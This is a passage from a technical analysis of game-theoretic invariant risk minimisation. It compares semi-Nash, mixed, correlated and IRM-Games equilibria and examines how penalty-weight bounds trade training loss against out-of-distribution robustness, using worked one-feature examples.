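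The two-number game has two stationary points (ψ, φ) at r = 0.5. One is (−1, −1/3), where the slope in ψ points out of the interval. The other is (1, 1), where both slopes are zero and g is 0. There, φ = 1 is the minimising player's best choice against ψ = 1, but ψ = 1 is not even a local maximum for the other player, because it minimises (ψ − 1)². Moving ψ to −1 raises g to 4, which is the value of G at φ = 1. The point φ = 0 is not stationary, because the slope of g in φ is −3 against ψ = 1 and 1 against ψ = −1. A search for stationary points would therefore accept the points where G is 8/3 and 4 and reject φ = 0, where G is 1.5.

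### Players who randomise

In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a probability distribution over its options, and neither can improve the expected value of g by changing only its own distribution. Jin and colleagues cite Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that such an equilibrium exists whenever g is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. The order of moves then doesn't matter, as long as neither player sees the outcome of the other's draw.

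In the mixed equilibrium of the two-number game at r = 0.5, φ is always 0, and ψ is −1 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Against that mixture, the expected slope of g in φ is zero at φ = 0, and both values of ψ are best responses to φ = 0. The expected value is 1.5, the same as at the semi-Nash equilibria.

The agreement is due to convexity. For any fixed ψ, g is convex in φ, so replacing a random φ with its mean never raises the expected g. The same reasoning applies to any game where g is convex in Φ and the set of allowed Φ is convex. The minimising player then gains nothing from randomising, and its semi-Nash choice is also part of a mixed equilibrium.

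Neural networks do not have this convexity, so a random choice among several models may have a lower worst-case expected loss than any single model. The cow game also lacks convexity, because its learner can only choose between two rules. Randomising lowered the worst-case number of errors there from 3 to 2.75, but only if the learner draws a new rule for each photograph and the opponent cannot see the draw. If the learner instead draws one rule and deploys it, and the opponent then picks the photographs, the average is (1/8)·8 + (7/8)·3 = 3.625 errors, which is worse than always using the shape rule.

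Jin and colleagues also show how to approximate a mixed equilibrium without handling whole distributions. Their method trains N models together to minimise their average loss against a single opponent, which is a larger min-max problem with its own global minimax point. The N required by their proof grows in proportion to the number of opponent parameters. The CelebA weight network has more than 131,000 parameters, so the guarantee would require a very large number of models.

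Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, find much smaller mixtures for a related game. One player picks model parameters θ to minimise a loss plus weighted constraint terms, and the other picks the weights λ to maximise the total. In their simple example, no single pair of θ and λ is a Nash equilibrium. The loss is concave on a rectangle, and three linear constraints allow only a triangle of points inside it. The total is also concave for any weights, so the best response is always a corner of the rectangle, and every corner violates a constraint. But if the functions are continuous and the sets are closed and bounded, a mixed equilibrium exists that uses at most m + 1 models for m constraints, with a single fixed λ.

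In practice, they save many snapshots of the model during training and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best mixture. They tried this on four corrupted versions of the MNIST digits, aiming for a low error on the worst of the four. The procedure kept only one of its 100 snapshots, though it could have mixed several, so the final classifier was not random. Its highest test error across the four versions was 1.67%, compared with 1.92% for a network trained on all four pooled.

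### The other "semi" equilibrium

Cotter and colleagues also define an equilibrium that weakens a classical condition for only one player. The follow-up paper *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) calls it the semi-coarse correlated equilibrium.

This kind of equilibrium is needed because some constraints are on counts. The follow-up gives the example of a classifier that awards free school lunches and must reach at least 95% of the neediest students. Such a count stays constant under most tiny changes to the parameters and then jumps, so its slope is no use for training. Cotter and colleagues give the θ player a smooth substitute for each constraint, while the λ player keeps the real count. The players then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium for such games.

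Correlated equilibria and their coarse and semi-coarse variants are joint distributions over pairs (θ, λ). A mediator draws a pair and tells each player only its own part. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain from a rule such as "whenever the mediator suggests a, play b instead." In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can do better on average by always playing one fixed action instead of following the suggestions, which is a weaker condition. In the semi-coarse version, the θ player has to meet only the weaker condition, while the λ player must be unable to gain from any rule for swapping actions.

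Cotter and colleagues' equilibrium therefore has a limited resemblance to a semi-Nash equilibrium beyond the name. In both, the player who sets the weights has to meet a stricter condition than the player who chooses the model. But Cotter and colleagues weaken the model player's condition to make a solution easier to compute. In a semi-Nash equilibrium, the model player has to find a global minimum of G, which is generally very hard.

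The semi-coarse condition yields a random classifier that nearly satisfies the real constraints on average and whose loss is nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the smooth substitutes. Cotter and colleagues tested it on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints required that, among people who did, each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) receive positive predictions at 95% or more of the overall rate. An unconstrained linear model had a test error of 14.2%, but the figure for Black people was only 81.6%. A mixture of three models had the same error and raised that figure to 94.9%, leaving women with the lowest, at 94.4%. The mixture satisfied the constraints on the training data but narrowly missed two of them on the test data, so even an exact equilibrium would guarantee little about new samples.

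### Environments as the players

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) is another game-theoretic version of IRM, and it does use Nash equilibria. Each training environment is a player. Environment e has its own classifier wᵉ, and predictions come from an ensemble that averages all the classifiers, applied to shared features Φ(x). Each environment chooses wᵉ to minimise the ensemble's risk on its own data. A Nash equilibrium is a set of classifiers where no environment can lower that risk by changing only its own classifier.

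*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* proves that, for the training environments, the ensembles at Nash equilibria are exactly the predictors that meet IRM's invariance constraint. The theorem requires the set of allowed classifiers to be closed under addition and under multiplication by any number, as linear classifiers with unbounded weights are. The ensemble is the average of the environments' classifiers, so with E environments, each one can make the ensemble equal any allowed classifier w′ by choosing E times w′ minus the sum of the other classifiers. If the ensemble were not optimal for some environment, that environment could lower its loss by changing its classifier, so the ensemble would not be at equilibrium. Conversely, if the ensemble is already optimal for every environment, no environment can lower its loss by changing its own classifier.

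The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A second result proves that one exists for linear classifiers when the weights lie in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior and the loss is convex and continuous in the weights. However, bounding the weights violates the closure condition, and the ensemble is guaranteed to be invariant only if all the weights lie strictly inside the set.

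In the one-feature example, let the feature be x and let the two environments choose coefficients a and b, so that the ensemble predicts with s = (a + b)/2. The optimal s is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second. Without bounds on a and b, no equilibrium exists, because each environment can always change its own coefficient to move s back to its optimum. This agrees with the theorem, since no nonzero coefficient is optimal in both environments. If both coefficients must lie between −5 and 5, the game settles at a = 5 and b = −3.6, where the bound stops the first environment from raising a further. The ensemble then has s = 0.7, which is optimal only in the second environment. Its error after the shift is 2.19, somewhat below the 2.44 of ordinary training but still far above the error of 1 from ignoring the feature.

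This game differs from OOD-TV-IRM in its players and in the purpose of its equilibrium. Each environment minimises its own risk, so the game is not zero-sum, and there is no penalty weight or player trying to increase a penalty. The feature extractor Φ is not a player in the Nash condition either. It is set first, the environments respond to it, and a learner can then search for the Φ whose equilibrium has the lowest total risk. The Nash condition replaces IRM's original constraint. Where the theorem applies, it ensures exact invariance across the training environments, while a semi-Nash equilibrium of OOD-TV-IRM can keep some variation if the reduction in training loss outweighs the penalty.

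On Colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues report a mean test accuracy of 59.9% over ten runs for a version of the game with fixed features, compared with 62.8% for IRM and about 10% for ERM. The game's results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against IRM's 9.6. On a similar data set of clothing pictures, a version that also learned Φ reached 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for IRM. But the experiments do not test the equilibrium directly. The players took turns improving their classifiers, and training accuracy on the clothing pictures eventually swung between roughly 88% and 75% as the ensemble relied more and then less on colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when this accuracy was low and the model relied least on colour. The theorem about equilibria does not apply to the resulting classifier, because it was chosen from a cycle.

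### Simultaneous or sequential play

Jin and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for most min-max training. It comes from games in which each side moves without seeing the other's choice, while most of these training problems have a fixed order of moves. When the min-max and max-min values differ, ignoring that order means solving a different problem from the one the modeller posed. The same criticism applies to local Nash equilibria, which also ignore the order of moves.

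The order of play matters less in some games than in others. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models spam filtering as a simultaneous game in which the mail provider chooses a filter and the sender chooses how to write the messages. The two sides minimize different losses, which need not be exact opposites, and under certain conditions the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous play is a reasonable description if neither side can inspect the other's choice before making its own, but it is less convincing if the sender can probe the filter for weeks before starting a campaign.

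Equilibrium can also be defended as a form of stability. Suppose the data depend on the model because an adversary looks for examples on which it does badly. If the model is a best response to the resulting data, it does not need to change when retrained on them. At least one such model exists if the loss is convex, the set of models is closed, bounded and convex, and the adversary's distribution of examples varies continuously with the model. Such a model does not necessarily have the lowest loss, though, because a different model might lead the adversary to easier examples.

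In a softened version of the two-number game at r = 0.5, the adversary plays ψ = 1 with probability 0.5 − 5φ when φ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and otherwise plays its best response. The only stable choice is φ = 1/23, with an expected g of about 1.497. A model builder who anticipates the adversary's reaction would choose φ = 1/43 and get about 1.488. That loss is slightly lower, but the choice is not stable, because some other φ would do better against the mixture of ψ that the adversary plays in response. Whether stability is worth the extra loss depends on how often the owner expects to retrain and how costly changes are.

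In a zero-sum game where the opponent plays an exact best response, the sequential and simultaneous notions conflict only when no Nash equilibrium exists, since every Nash equilibrium also minimises G. The conflict matters for OOD-TV-IRM because its games can easily lack a Nash equilibrium, as with the CelebA network. The sequential notion suits OOD-TV-IRM better because the modeller discards the weight network after training. The simultaneous notions would be more relevant if the opponent were a real agent who kept playing.

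The points in the last column are pairs (ψ, φ) in the two-number game at r = 0.5. The statements about existence assume continuous objectives on closed and bounded sets unless the table gives other conditions.

| Notion | What it requires | Does one always exist? | What it implies for the worst case | Two-number game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Each choice is a best response to the other | No | Φ minimises G | None |
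| Semi-Nash (global minimax) | Ψ is a best response; Φ minimises G | Yes | Lowest G for a single model | (−1, 0) and (1, 0); G = 1.5 |
| Local Nash | Neither player gains from a small move | No | Protection only against nearby replies | (−1, −1/3); G = 8/3 |
| Local minimax | Φ is locally best when Ψ can reply with a small move | No | Protection only against nearby replies | (−1, −1/3); G = 8/3 |
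| First-order stationary | No allowed move helps a player to first order | Yes, on convex sets with continuous slopes | None | (−1, −1/3) and (1, 1); G = 8/3 and 4 |
| Mixed | Neither player gains by changing its distribution | Yes | Lowest worst-case expected g, if the opponent cannot see the draw | φ = 0; ψ = −1 three times in four; expected g = 1.5 |
| Semi-coarse correlated | θ cannot gain from a constant choice, nor λ from swaps | An approximate one, with convex loss and substitutes | Constraints nearly hold on average in training | Different game |
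| Nash in IRM Games | No environment gains by changing its own classifier | No; yes for bounded linear classifiers with convex loss | No bound on G; exact invariance in training under the closure condition | Different game |

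## How the penalty weight trades training loss against robustness

Wang and colleagues argue that OOD-TV-IRM balances training loss against OOD generalisation at a semi-Nash equilibrium. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The feature extractor Φ minimises the whole objective, training loss plus weighted penalty, and so comes to rely on features that are invariant across environments.
2. The weight network Ψ maximises the penalty, so Φ has to cope with the most adverse conditions that spurious features can create.
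3. At a semi-Nash equilibrium Ψ has done its worst against Φ, and Φ is the best choice given that Ψ will do so. The result is a balance between the two goals.

The weak step is the second. "Most adverse" suggests a hostile environment, but Ψ only chooses what to multiply V(Φ) by.

V is never negative, so g rises with λ whenever V is positive, and nothing in the objective pushes the weight down to balance this. The gradient of g in Ψ is V(Φ) times the gradient of λ in Ψ, so V affects the strength of the upward push but not its direction. An exact best response therefore produces the largest weight that the allowed parameters can give. If Λ(Φ) is that largest weight, Φ minimises L(Φ) + Λ(Φ)V(Φ).

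The bound on Ψ's parameters sets the trade-off between training loss and robustness. A looser bound raises Λ and can move the minimum, so each bound has its own equilibrium, and the definition includes no rule for choosing between bounds. If Λ has the same value M for every Φ, the game has the same solutions as ordinary penalised training with λ fixed at M, and the modeller sets the bound by hand instead of λ.

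Other papers treat the weight as an explicit choice by the modeller. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), λ controls the trade-off between prediction risk and departure from invariance. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes λ in IRM as a measure of how strictly one wants to enforce the invariance constraint. OOD-TV-IRM requires the same choice, but leaves it implicit in the size of a parameter set.

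### One feature and a limit on the weight

The one-feature regression shows how much can depend on the limit. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 in training and −0.5 after the shift, its average training loss is 0.36 + (s − 0.8)² and its loss after the shift is 1 + s + s². In the ℓ2 form, which is smooth and easier to work with, the variation penalty is

V(s) = 4s²((s − 0.8)² + 0.01).

V is zero at s = 0 and small near s = 0.8, and in between it rises to about 0.11.

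Suppose λ can take any value from 0 to M. Ψ's best response is λ = M, so the best s minimises the training loss plus M·V(s). At M = 25 this sum is 1 + 2u + 100u², with u = s(s − 0.8). It is lowest at u = −0.01, which gives two coefficients, s ≈ 0.787 and s ≈ 0.013. If M is smaller than 25, the best s lies between 0.787 and 0.8, and if M is larger, it lies below 0.013.

| Limit M on the weight | Best s | Training loss | Loss after the shift |
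|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.36 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0.791 | 0.36 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.788 | 0.36 | 2.41 |
| just below 25 | 0.787 | 0.36 | 2.41 |
| just above 25 | 0.013 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the limit from 0 to almost 25 has almost no effect, but a slight further increase makes the model drop the feature. No limit produces an intermediate coefficient such as 0.4, which would give a training loss of 0.52 and a loss of 1.56 after the shift.

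At M = 25 exactly, both coefficients are semi-Nash equilibria with the same G of 0.99, but one has more than twice the other's loss after the shift. They are also Nash equilibria, because the best weight does not depend on s. A pair can therefore meet either definition and still perform badly after the shift.

The ℓ1 form behaves similarly. As the limit rises to about 3.6, s falls from 0.8 to 0.7, where the slope in one of the two environments is zero. s stays at 0.7 until the limit reaches about 32, then jumps to about 0.01. Before the jump, the loss on the shifted data is 2.19.

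The trade-off is severe in this example because it contains no invariant feature. In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, regressing on the cause X₁ alone with coefficient 1 gives zero variation, so that predictor incurs no penalty, however large the weight. Here, only the constant prediction 0 has zero variation, so full invariance gives up the entire reduction in training loss that the feature provided.

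For the bound, Wang and colleagues have in mind the largest number a computer can store, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the 32-bit format common in deep learning. A weight this large would shrink s to about 10⁻³⁹, and a variation of just 10⁻³⁰ would add more than 300 million to the objective. Training loss would then affect only the choice among extractors with practically no variation.

Real data make this worse, because an invariant feature measured on a finite sample usually shows a small slope in each environment by chance, and a weight of that size would penalize it severely. A flexible network could instead be trained until the sampled slopes vanish, but it would then be fitting noise. If the bound is taken literally, the equilibrium is hard to describe as a balance, because it gives invariance almost absolute priority over training loss.

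### The weight that would match the worst case

The case for a varying weight comes from Theorem 3.8 of Lai and Wang. The theorem concerns an ideal situation in which the averages run over all environments, including those that nobody has seen. It has three parts:

- A constant λ cannot in general reproduce the OOD goal.
- For each Φ with positive variation, some weight λ_Φ ≥ 0 makes the average loss plus λ_Φ·V(Φ) equal to the worst-case risk.
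- With these weights, the penalised problem and the worst-case problem have the same solutions.

The weight in the second part is the gap between worst-case and average risk, divided by V(Φ). This weight makes the two objectives the same function of Φ, which proves the third part. To cover the case where the variation is zero, the theorem assumes that the risk changes at a bounded rate in w. The risk is then constant, so any weight works. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* takes the same approach to editing a trained model. It gives a counterexample for fixed λ, then proves that a suitable varying λ exists.

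Lai and Wang prove the first part with a small example. A model w·Φ has to fit the constant −1, with Φ between −1 and 1 and w uniformly distributed between −0.9 and 0.1. The loss is the absolute error, 1 + wΦ. The worst-case loss is 1 + 0.1Φ for positive Φ and 1 − 0.9Φ for negative Φ, so it is smallest at Φ = 0. But the average loss is 1 − 0.4Φ and the penalty is Φ², so with a constant λ above 0.2 the penalized loss is smallest at Φ = 0.2/λ, which is never zero.

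This failure is modest, since a large enough constant weight brings the result as close to zero as desired. The exact weight in the same example is 0.5/|Φ|, which grows without limit as Φ approaches the solution.

In the one-feature example, with the ℓ1 form and three equally weighted environments (the two from training and the shifted one), the theorem gives these weights:

| s | Average loss | Worst-case loss | V, ℓ1 form | Exact weight |
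|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 2.44 | 0.640 | 2.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 0.206 | 3.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.018 | 9.75 |

At s = 0.8, for example, the slopes have sizes 0.16, 0.16 and 2.08. Their mean is 0.8, so V is 0.64, and (2.44 − 1.05)/0.64 is about 2.17. With the training environments alone, the required value was about 81, because they contain so little of the variation that matters.

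Including the shifted environment in the averages helps more here than letting the weight vary. A constant weight of 2.17 gives s ≈ 0.08 and a loss of 1.08 after the shift, close to the optimum of 1. Lai and Wang prove a similar theorem for the version that infers its environments, where the penalty uses the steepest slope instead of the mean. In that version, the exact weights are 0.32 at s = 0.8 and 1.34 at s = 0.4.

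OOD-TV-IRM makes the penalty weight depend on Φ, as in this theorem, but does not use the theorem's value for the weight. The worst-case risk does not appear in g, so nothing makes a player maximising g stop at a weight of 2.17 when s is 0.8.

The exact weight also conflicts with an assumption in Wang and colleagues' existence theorem, which they do not discuss. They assume that λ is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so it must have a largest value. The exact weight in the table above has no largest value, since it grows roughly like 0.88/s as s approaches zero. Neither does 0.5/|Φ| in Lai and Wang's own example. A weight network that satisfies the theorem's assumption therefore cannot produce the exact weight everywhere in either case.

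### Is the weight a Lagrange multiplier?

Wang and colleagues call their learned weight "exactly the Lagrangian multiplier", but it only resembles one, because a true multiplier has no upper limit and does not take Φ as an input.

In well-behaved problems, a multiplier also settles at a finite value, which is the rate at which the best attainable training loss would fall if the modeller relaxed the constraint slightly. The ceiling on λ in OOD-TV-IRM does not measure this rate, because it comes from the bound on Ψ's parameters.

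In the one-feature example, no finite multiplier exists. If the modeller allows a small variation ε, s can rise from 0 to about √(ε/2.6), and the training loss falls by about √ε. Allowing a variation of 0.0001 lowers the loss by about 0.01, which is 100 times the variation, and allowing 0.000001 lowers it by about 1,000 times the variation. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. The problem is fairly general, because a smooth V is flat at its minimum of zero and so cannot offset the slope of the training loss there, however large the weight.

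A constraint with a tolerance, V(Φ) ≤ ε, works better. Its penalty term is λ·(V(Φ) − ε), so the maximiser gains by raising λ when the variation is above ε and by lowering it when the variation is below. With ε = 0.02 and weights between 0 and M, the one-feature game has its min-max solution at s = 0.1 for every M above about 94. The training loss there is 0.85, and the loss after the shift is 1.11. The modeller still has to choose ε, but ε sets the acceptable variation directly, unlike a bound on network parameters.

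### A smaller penalty for smaller parameters

Because λ takes Φ as an input, changing the feature extractor can lower both the largest weight and the variation. How this works depends on the network. Most published weight networks have one hidden layer and end in a softplus function. Suppose the hidden layer has n units, and every number in Ψ must lie between −B and B.

As in the CelebA network, the best response matches the signs of the first-layer weights to those of Φ's parameters and pushes every number in Ψ to its limit. Each hidden unit then outputs B‖Φ‖₁ + B, where ‖Φ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of Φ's parameters. The second layer multiplies each of the n outputs by B and adds a bias of B, so the largest weight is

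Λ(Φ) = softplus(nB(B‖Φ‖₁ + B) + B).

For inputs above about 5, softplus is almost equal to its input, so Λ(Φ) is then close to nB²(‖Φ‖₁ + 1) + B.

The bound B is squared and multiplied by the number of units, so small changes in it matter. Suppose a network with 16 hidden units, as in the CelebA experiment, takes the single number s from the one-feature example as input, and the penalty has the ℓ2 form. Raising B from 0.9 to 1 then lowers s at equilibrium from about 0.78 to about 0.02, and the loss after the shift from 2.40 to 1.02. If B were the largest 32-bit number, the best response would need a weight greater than B², which would overflow.

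The formula depends on the size of Φ's parameters but not on the environments. With one hidden unit and B = 1, the largest weight is 2.86 at s = 0.8, 2.49 at s = 0.4 and 2.22 at s = 0.1. The exact weights in the table above rise over the same values of s, from 2.17 to 3.37 to 9.75, as the theorem requires, but the network's weight falls.

The penalty can lead to a worse choice of features. Suppose two extractors have the same training loss, but one has variation 0.02 and ‖Φ‖₁ = 9, and the other has variation 0.03 and ‖Φ‖₁ = 4. For large B, their penalties are roughly proportional to (1 + 9) · 0.02 = 0.20 and (1 + 4) · 0.03 = 0.15. The minimising player therefore chooses the second extractor, even though it has more variation.

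Some reductions in ‖Φ‖₁ do not change the predictions. For example, a hidden unit in Φ might only set negative values to zero. If the absolute values of its incoming parameters add up to 9 and its outgoing weight is 1, dividing the incoming parameters by 3 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 3 leaves its contribution to the output the same but lowers its share of ‖Φ‖₁ from 10 to 6.

Shrinking Φ's parameters can lower Λ only as far as softplus(nB² + B), its value when they are all zero. Training still pushes the parameters toward small values, and more strongly as the variation grows. Modellers often penalise parameter size deliberately, and the penalty may do some good here too, but this is different from adapting the weight to the worst environment.

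### The same trade-off as a Pareto problem

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats training loss and the invariance penalty as separate objectives, without first adding them together. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such models form the Pareto front.

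They report that a badly tuned IRMv1 weight is either too weak to enforce invariance or so strong that the model misses useful patterns. Even careful tuning may not be enough, because minimising a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal models whatever the weight. Minimising the sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the Pareto front until it touches, and a straight line cannot touch the bottom of a dent in the front.

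The one-feature example has such a dent. In the ℓ2 form, s = 0.1 has a training loss of 0.85 and a variation of 0.02. It is Pareto optimal because only smaller coefficients have less variation, and their training loss is higher. But s = 0.1 is a stationary point of the weighted sum only when λ is about 4.07, and at that weight the sum is 0.93 at s = 0.1 and 0.46 at s = 0.8. No λ makes s = 0.1, or any other Pareto-optimal coefficient between about 0.013 and 0.115, minimize the weighted sum, which is why the best s jumps at M = 25.

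One coefficient can Pareto-dominate another and still do worse on shifted data. The coefficient 0.8 dominates 0.4 because its training loss and its variation V are both lower, but after the shift its loss is higher, 2.44 against 1.56. V is small near 0.8 because nearly the same rule holds there in both training environments, but the shift breaks that rule.

Chen and colleagues' method, PAIR, replaces the fixed weight with a preference, in which the modeller gives each objective a number. The method looks for a Pareto-optimal model at which the products of each objective and its number are equal. For example, the preference (1, 42.5) selects s = 0.1, because 1 · 0.85 = 42.5 · 0.02. PAIR first trains on the ordinary loss alone. It then recalculates the objectives' weights at every step to move towards the preferred point while keeping any objective from growing too large.

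Users still have to choose the preference. Ideally each number would be the inverse of the corresponding loss at the desired solution, but knowing those losses would mean already knowing most of the answer. The exact weight in Theorem 3.8 has a similar problem. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues rank the invariance terms far above the training loss, with preferences of 1 for the training loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for a third objective, the variance of the loss across environments.

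The third objective is needed because the IRMv1 penalty can miss variation between environments altogether. In a problem from Kamath and colleagues, the target Y is 1 or −1 at random. One feature equals Y, but with a 10% chance that its sign is flipped in both training environments. For a second feature, the chance of a flip is 11% in one environment and 40% in the other. The original IRM uses only the first feature. But another predictor also satisfies the zero-slope condition in both environments and has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it.

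A learned weight cannot correct this, though Wang and colleagues do not consider the case. Both predictors have V = 0 in either form, so their penalty is zero for every λ, even one that depends on Φ. G then equals the training loss for both, and the worst-case objective ranks the wrong predictor first. In problems of this kind, adding the variance of the losses provably leaves only the predictors that the original IRM allows.

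The experiments suggest that both the extra objective and the search method help. On a version of Colored MNIST based on this failure, where the best possible accuracy is 90%, IRMv1 reached 76.8%. Adding the variance term with ordinary weights raised this to 81.6%, and PAIR reached 83.7%. Across six data sets with realistic shifts, the average ranks among nine methods were 2.17 for PAIR, 4.00 for IRMv1 with the variance term, 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1 alone. But on wildlife photographs, ERM scored 30.8, higher than PAIR at 27.9 and IRMv1 at 15.1, though one feature-alignment method scored higher still.

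Chen and colleagues also used the preference to choose among already trained models, and the results clearly show the tradeoff. For IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, accuracy in the environment with reversed colours rose from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still far below chance for a task with two classes. In the other two environments, it fell from 72.3% to 67.4% and from 72.6% to 64.8%.

### A case for the largest weight

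Wang and colleagues could drop the word "balance" and defend the largest weight as a precaution. If Λ(Φ) is large enough that L(Φ) + Λ(Φ)V(Φ) is at least the worst-case risk for every Φ, then G is an upper bound on that risk, and nobody has to know the exact weight. The equilibrium minimizes this bound, so its worst-case risk cannot exceed the training loss of any extractor with zero variation.

The one-feature example comes close to this. With the ℓ2 form and a limit of 100, the equilibrium has G ≈ 0.998, while the actual worst case is 1.003. The bound fails slightly because a coefficient as small as 0.003 would need a weight of about 325, which is above the limit. The shortfall is only 0.006, and raising the limit to 1,000 reduces it to about 0.0006.

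A predictor with zero variation meets the condition only if its worst-case risk is no higher than its average training loss. The unwanted predictor in the problem from Kamath and colleagues fails this test even on the training data, because its loss differs between training environments, and changing the penalty weight can't fix that. The defence therefore depends on whether low variation in training limits the loss in other environments, including unseen ones.

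Where that assumption holds, the argument supports a high ceiling, and the modeller has to accept the resulting training loss. Stopping training well before λ reached its ceiling could still produce a milder compromise, but the trained model would not be at the semi-Nash equilibrium, and the trade-off would depend partly on the learning rates and the stopping time.

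## What the equilibrium says about unseen environments

Both players in OOD-TV-IRM use only training data, but the method is meant for unseen environments. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why an invariance penalty cannot in general guarantee good results there: the penalty weight is too inflexible, and the training environments are not diverse enough. Their learned weight addresses only the first problem, because the weight network can rescale the variation in the training data but cannot add to it.

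### The target and an assumption about the classifier

The formal goal is to choose the Φ with the lowest worst-case risk over all possible environments. This requires knowing which environments are possible, and training data cannot establish that. In the one-feature example, the training correlations are 0.9 and 0.7. If any correlation from −1 to 1 could occur later, a coefficient s has a worst-case loss of (1 + |s|)², and the best choice is s = 0. If later correlations can only lie between 0.5 and 0.9, the best choice is s = 0.5, with a worst-case loss of 0.75. The game objective g is the same in both cases, so its equilibrium is too. With a high limit on the weight, the equilibrium is close to s = 0, which suits the first case but is too cautious for the second.

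A penalty on the classifier's slope can stand in for this goal only if changing the environment amounts to changing the classifier. Lai and Wang assume this in their Condition 2a, which requires that R(Φ,e) = R(w(e)∘Φ) for every environment e. The environment can therefore affect the loss only through w. Under this condition, their Theorem 3.7 replaces the maximum over environments with a maximum over the classifiers that the environments produce. Wang and colleagues state their goal in that form.

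Condition 2a is a strong assumption because real environments change the data rather than the classifier w. In the one-feature example, w would have to turn the loss 1 − 1.8s + s² into 1 − 1.4s + s² for every s, just by rescaling s. The s² term requires w to be 1 or −1, and neither turns 1.8 into 1.4, so the condition fails. In IRMv1, which fixes w at 1, the condition would require the loss to be equal in all environments. The condition does hold in Lai and Wang's function-fitting example, where the environment changes only w by construction.

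### Covering the environments in advance

Lai and Wang then ask when training environments can stand in for all possible ones. Their answer uses a σ-algebra, the list of groups of environments to which a probability measure can assign a weight. Theorem 3.11 gives the "minimum requirement" that the set of all possible environments be one of the groups on the training list, so the training environments must already include every environment that could occur later. By Corollary 3.12, it is sufficient for the training list to also contain every group that matters among all environments. For example, if wet and dry grass matter separately in deployment, a training measure that can assign a weight only to grass as a whole is too coarse.

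The proof does not fully justify the word "minimum". Lai and Wang show that coverage makes the necessary averages well defined, so that their result about the exact weight carries over, but they do not show that a model trained without coverage must fail. In the one-feature example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 are enough to push s close to 0, and s = 0 has the lowest worst-case loss if a correlation of −0.5 can also occur. Coverage matters for making the training objective equal to the worst-case risk, but training may find a good Φ without it. A modeller with data from every possible environment could also minimise the largest risk directly, without any penalty.

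Lai and Wang acknowledge that full coverage may seem impossible and suggest building new environments from the training ones. A model trained on pictures of grass and desert might learn to handle a landscape that is half of each, or perhaps even a forest, but it is unlikely to handle outer space. ZIN and OOD-TV-Minimax combine environments using non-negative weights that sum to 1, so in the one-feature example they can only produce correlations between 0.7 and 0.9.

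Risk extrapolation (REx), another method that Lai and Wang discuss, also allows negative weights. Taking −6 times the loss at correlation 0.9 plus 7 times the loss at 0.7 gives exactly the loss at −0.5. If a modeller minimises the worst such combination and lets the weights go down to −1, the result is s = 0.5. Once they can go down to −3.5, it is s = 0. Extrapolation can therefore reach the shifted environment, but the modeller has to decide how far to extrapolate, and the training data do not settle that either. (The common form of REx penalises the variance of the training losses instead.)

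Inferring environments can also help by separating groups that pooling had hidden. Suppose that 5% of a data set has a correlation of −0.5 and the rest has about 0.87, so that the pooled correlation is 0.8. If the data are treated as one environment, they show no variation at s = 0.8, and the penalty is 0. But the slope in the small group is 2.08. If the year of collection separates the two groups, an environment network that puts all its weight on the small group raises the penalty to 4.33. This works only if the unusual group is already in the data and can be identified from the side information.

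### When the training environments agree

Now let both training correlations be 0.8. The average training loss is still 0.36 + (s − 0.8)², and the slope in w is 2s(s − 0.8) in both environments. At s = 0.8, the training loss is at its minimum and V is zero, so this coefficient minimises the loss plus λV for every λ. It forms a semi-Nash equilibrium with any Ψ, and also a Nash equilibrium. After the shift, its loss is 2.44, the same as for ordinary training. Increasing λ would not remove the feature, and neither would adding more environments with a correlation of 0.8.

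An unstable feature is almost as hard to remove when its correlations nearly agree across the training environments. If the correlations are 0.8 + δ and 0.8 − δ and the penalty has the ℓ2 form, the model drops the feature only when the limit on the weight exceeds 1/(4δ²). This threshold is 25 for δ = 0.1, as in the original example, but 2,500 for δ = 0.01. With 1,000 Gaussian samples per environment, the sampling error in an estimated correlation of 0.8 is typically about 0.01. A limit high enough to remove the feature with δ = 0.01 could therefore also remove a stable one.

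Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Lai and Wang use as a baseline, drops the penalty and minimises the largest loss among the training environments. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, the second environment has the larger loss for any positive s, so the group DRO solution is that environment's optimum, s = 0.7. Its loss is at most 0.51 in any mixture of the two environments, but rises to 2.19 when the correlation shifts to −0.5. An equilibrium with a high weight limit has a loss of about 1 in all of these environments. Group DRO is therefore clearly better if later environments resemble mixtures of the training ones, and the penalty helps only if later environments differ in the same way as the training ones but well beyond the range seen in training.

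### Many unreliable features, few environments

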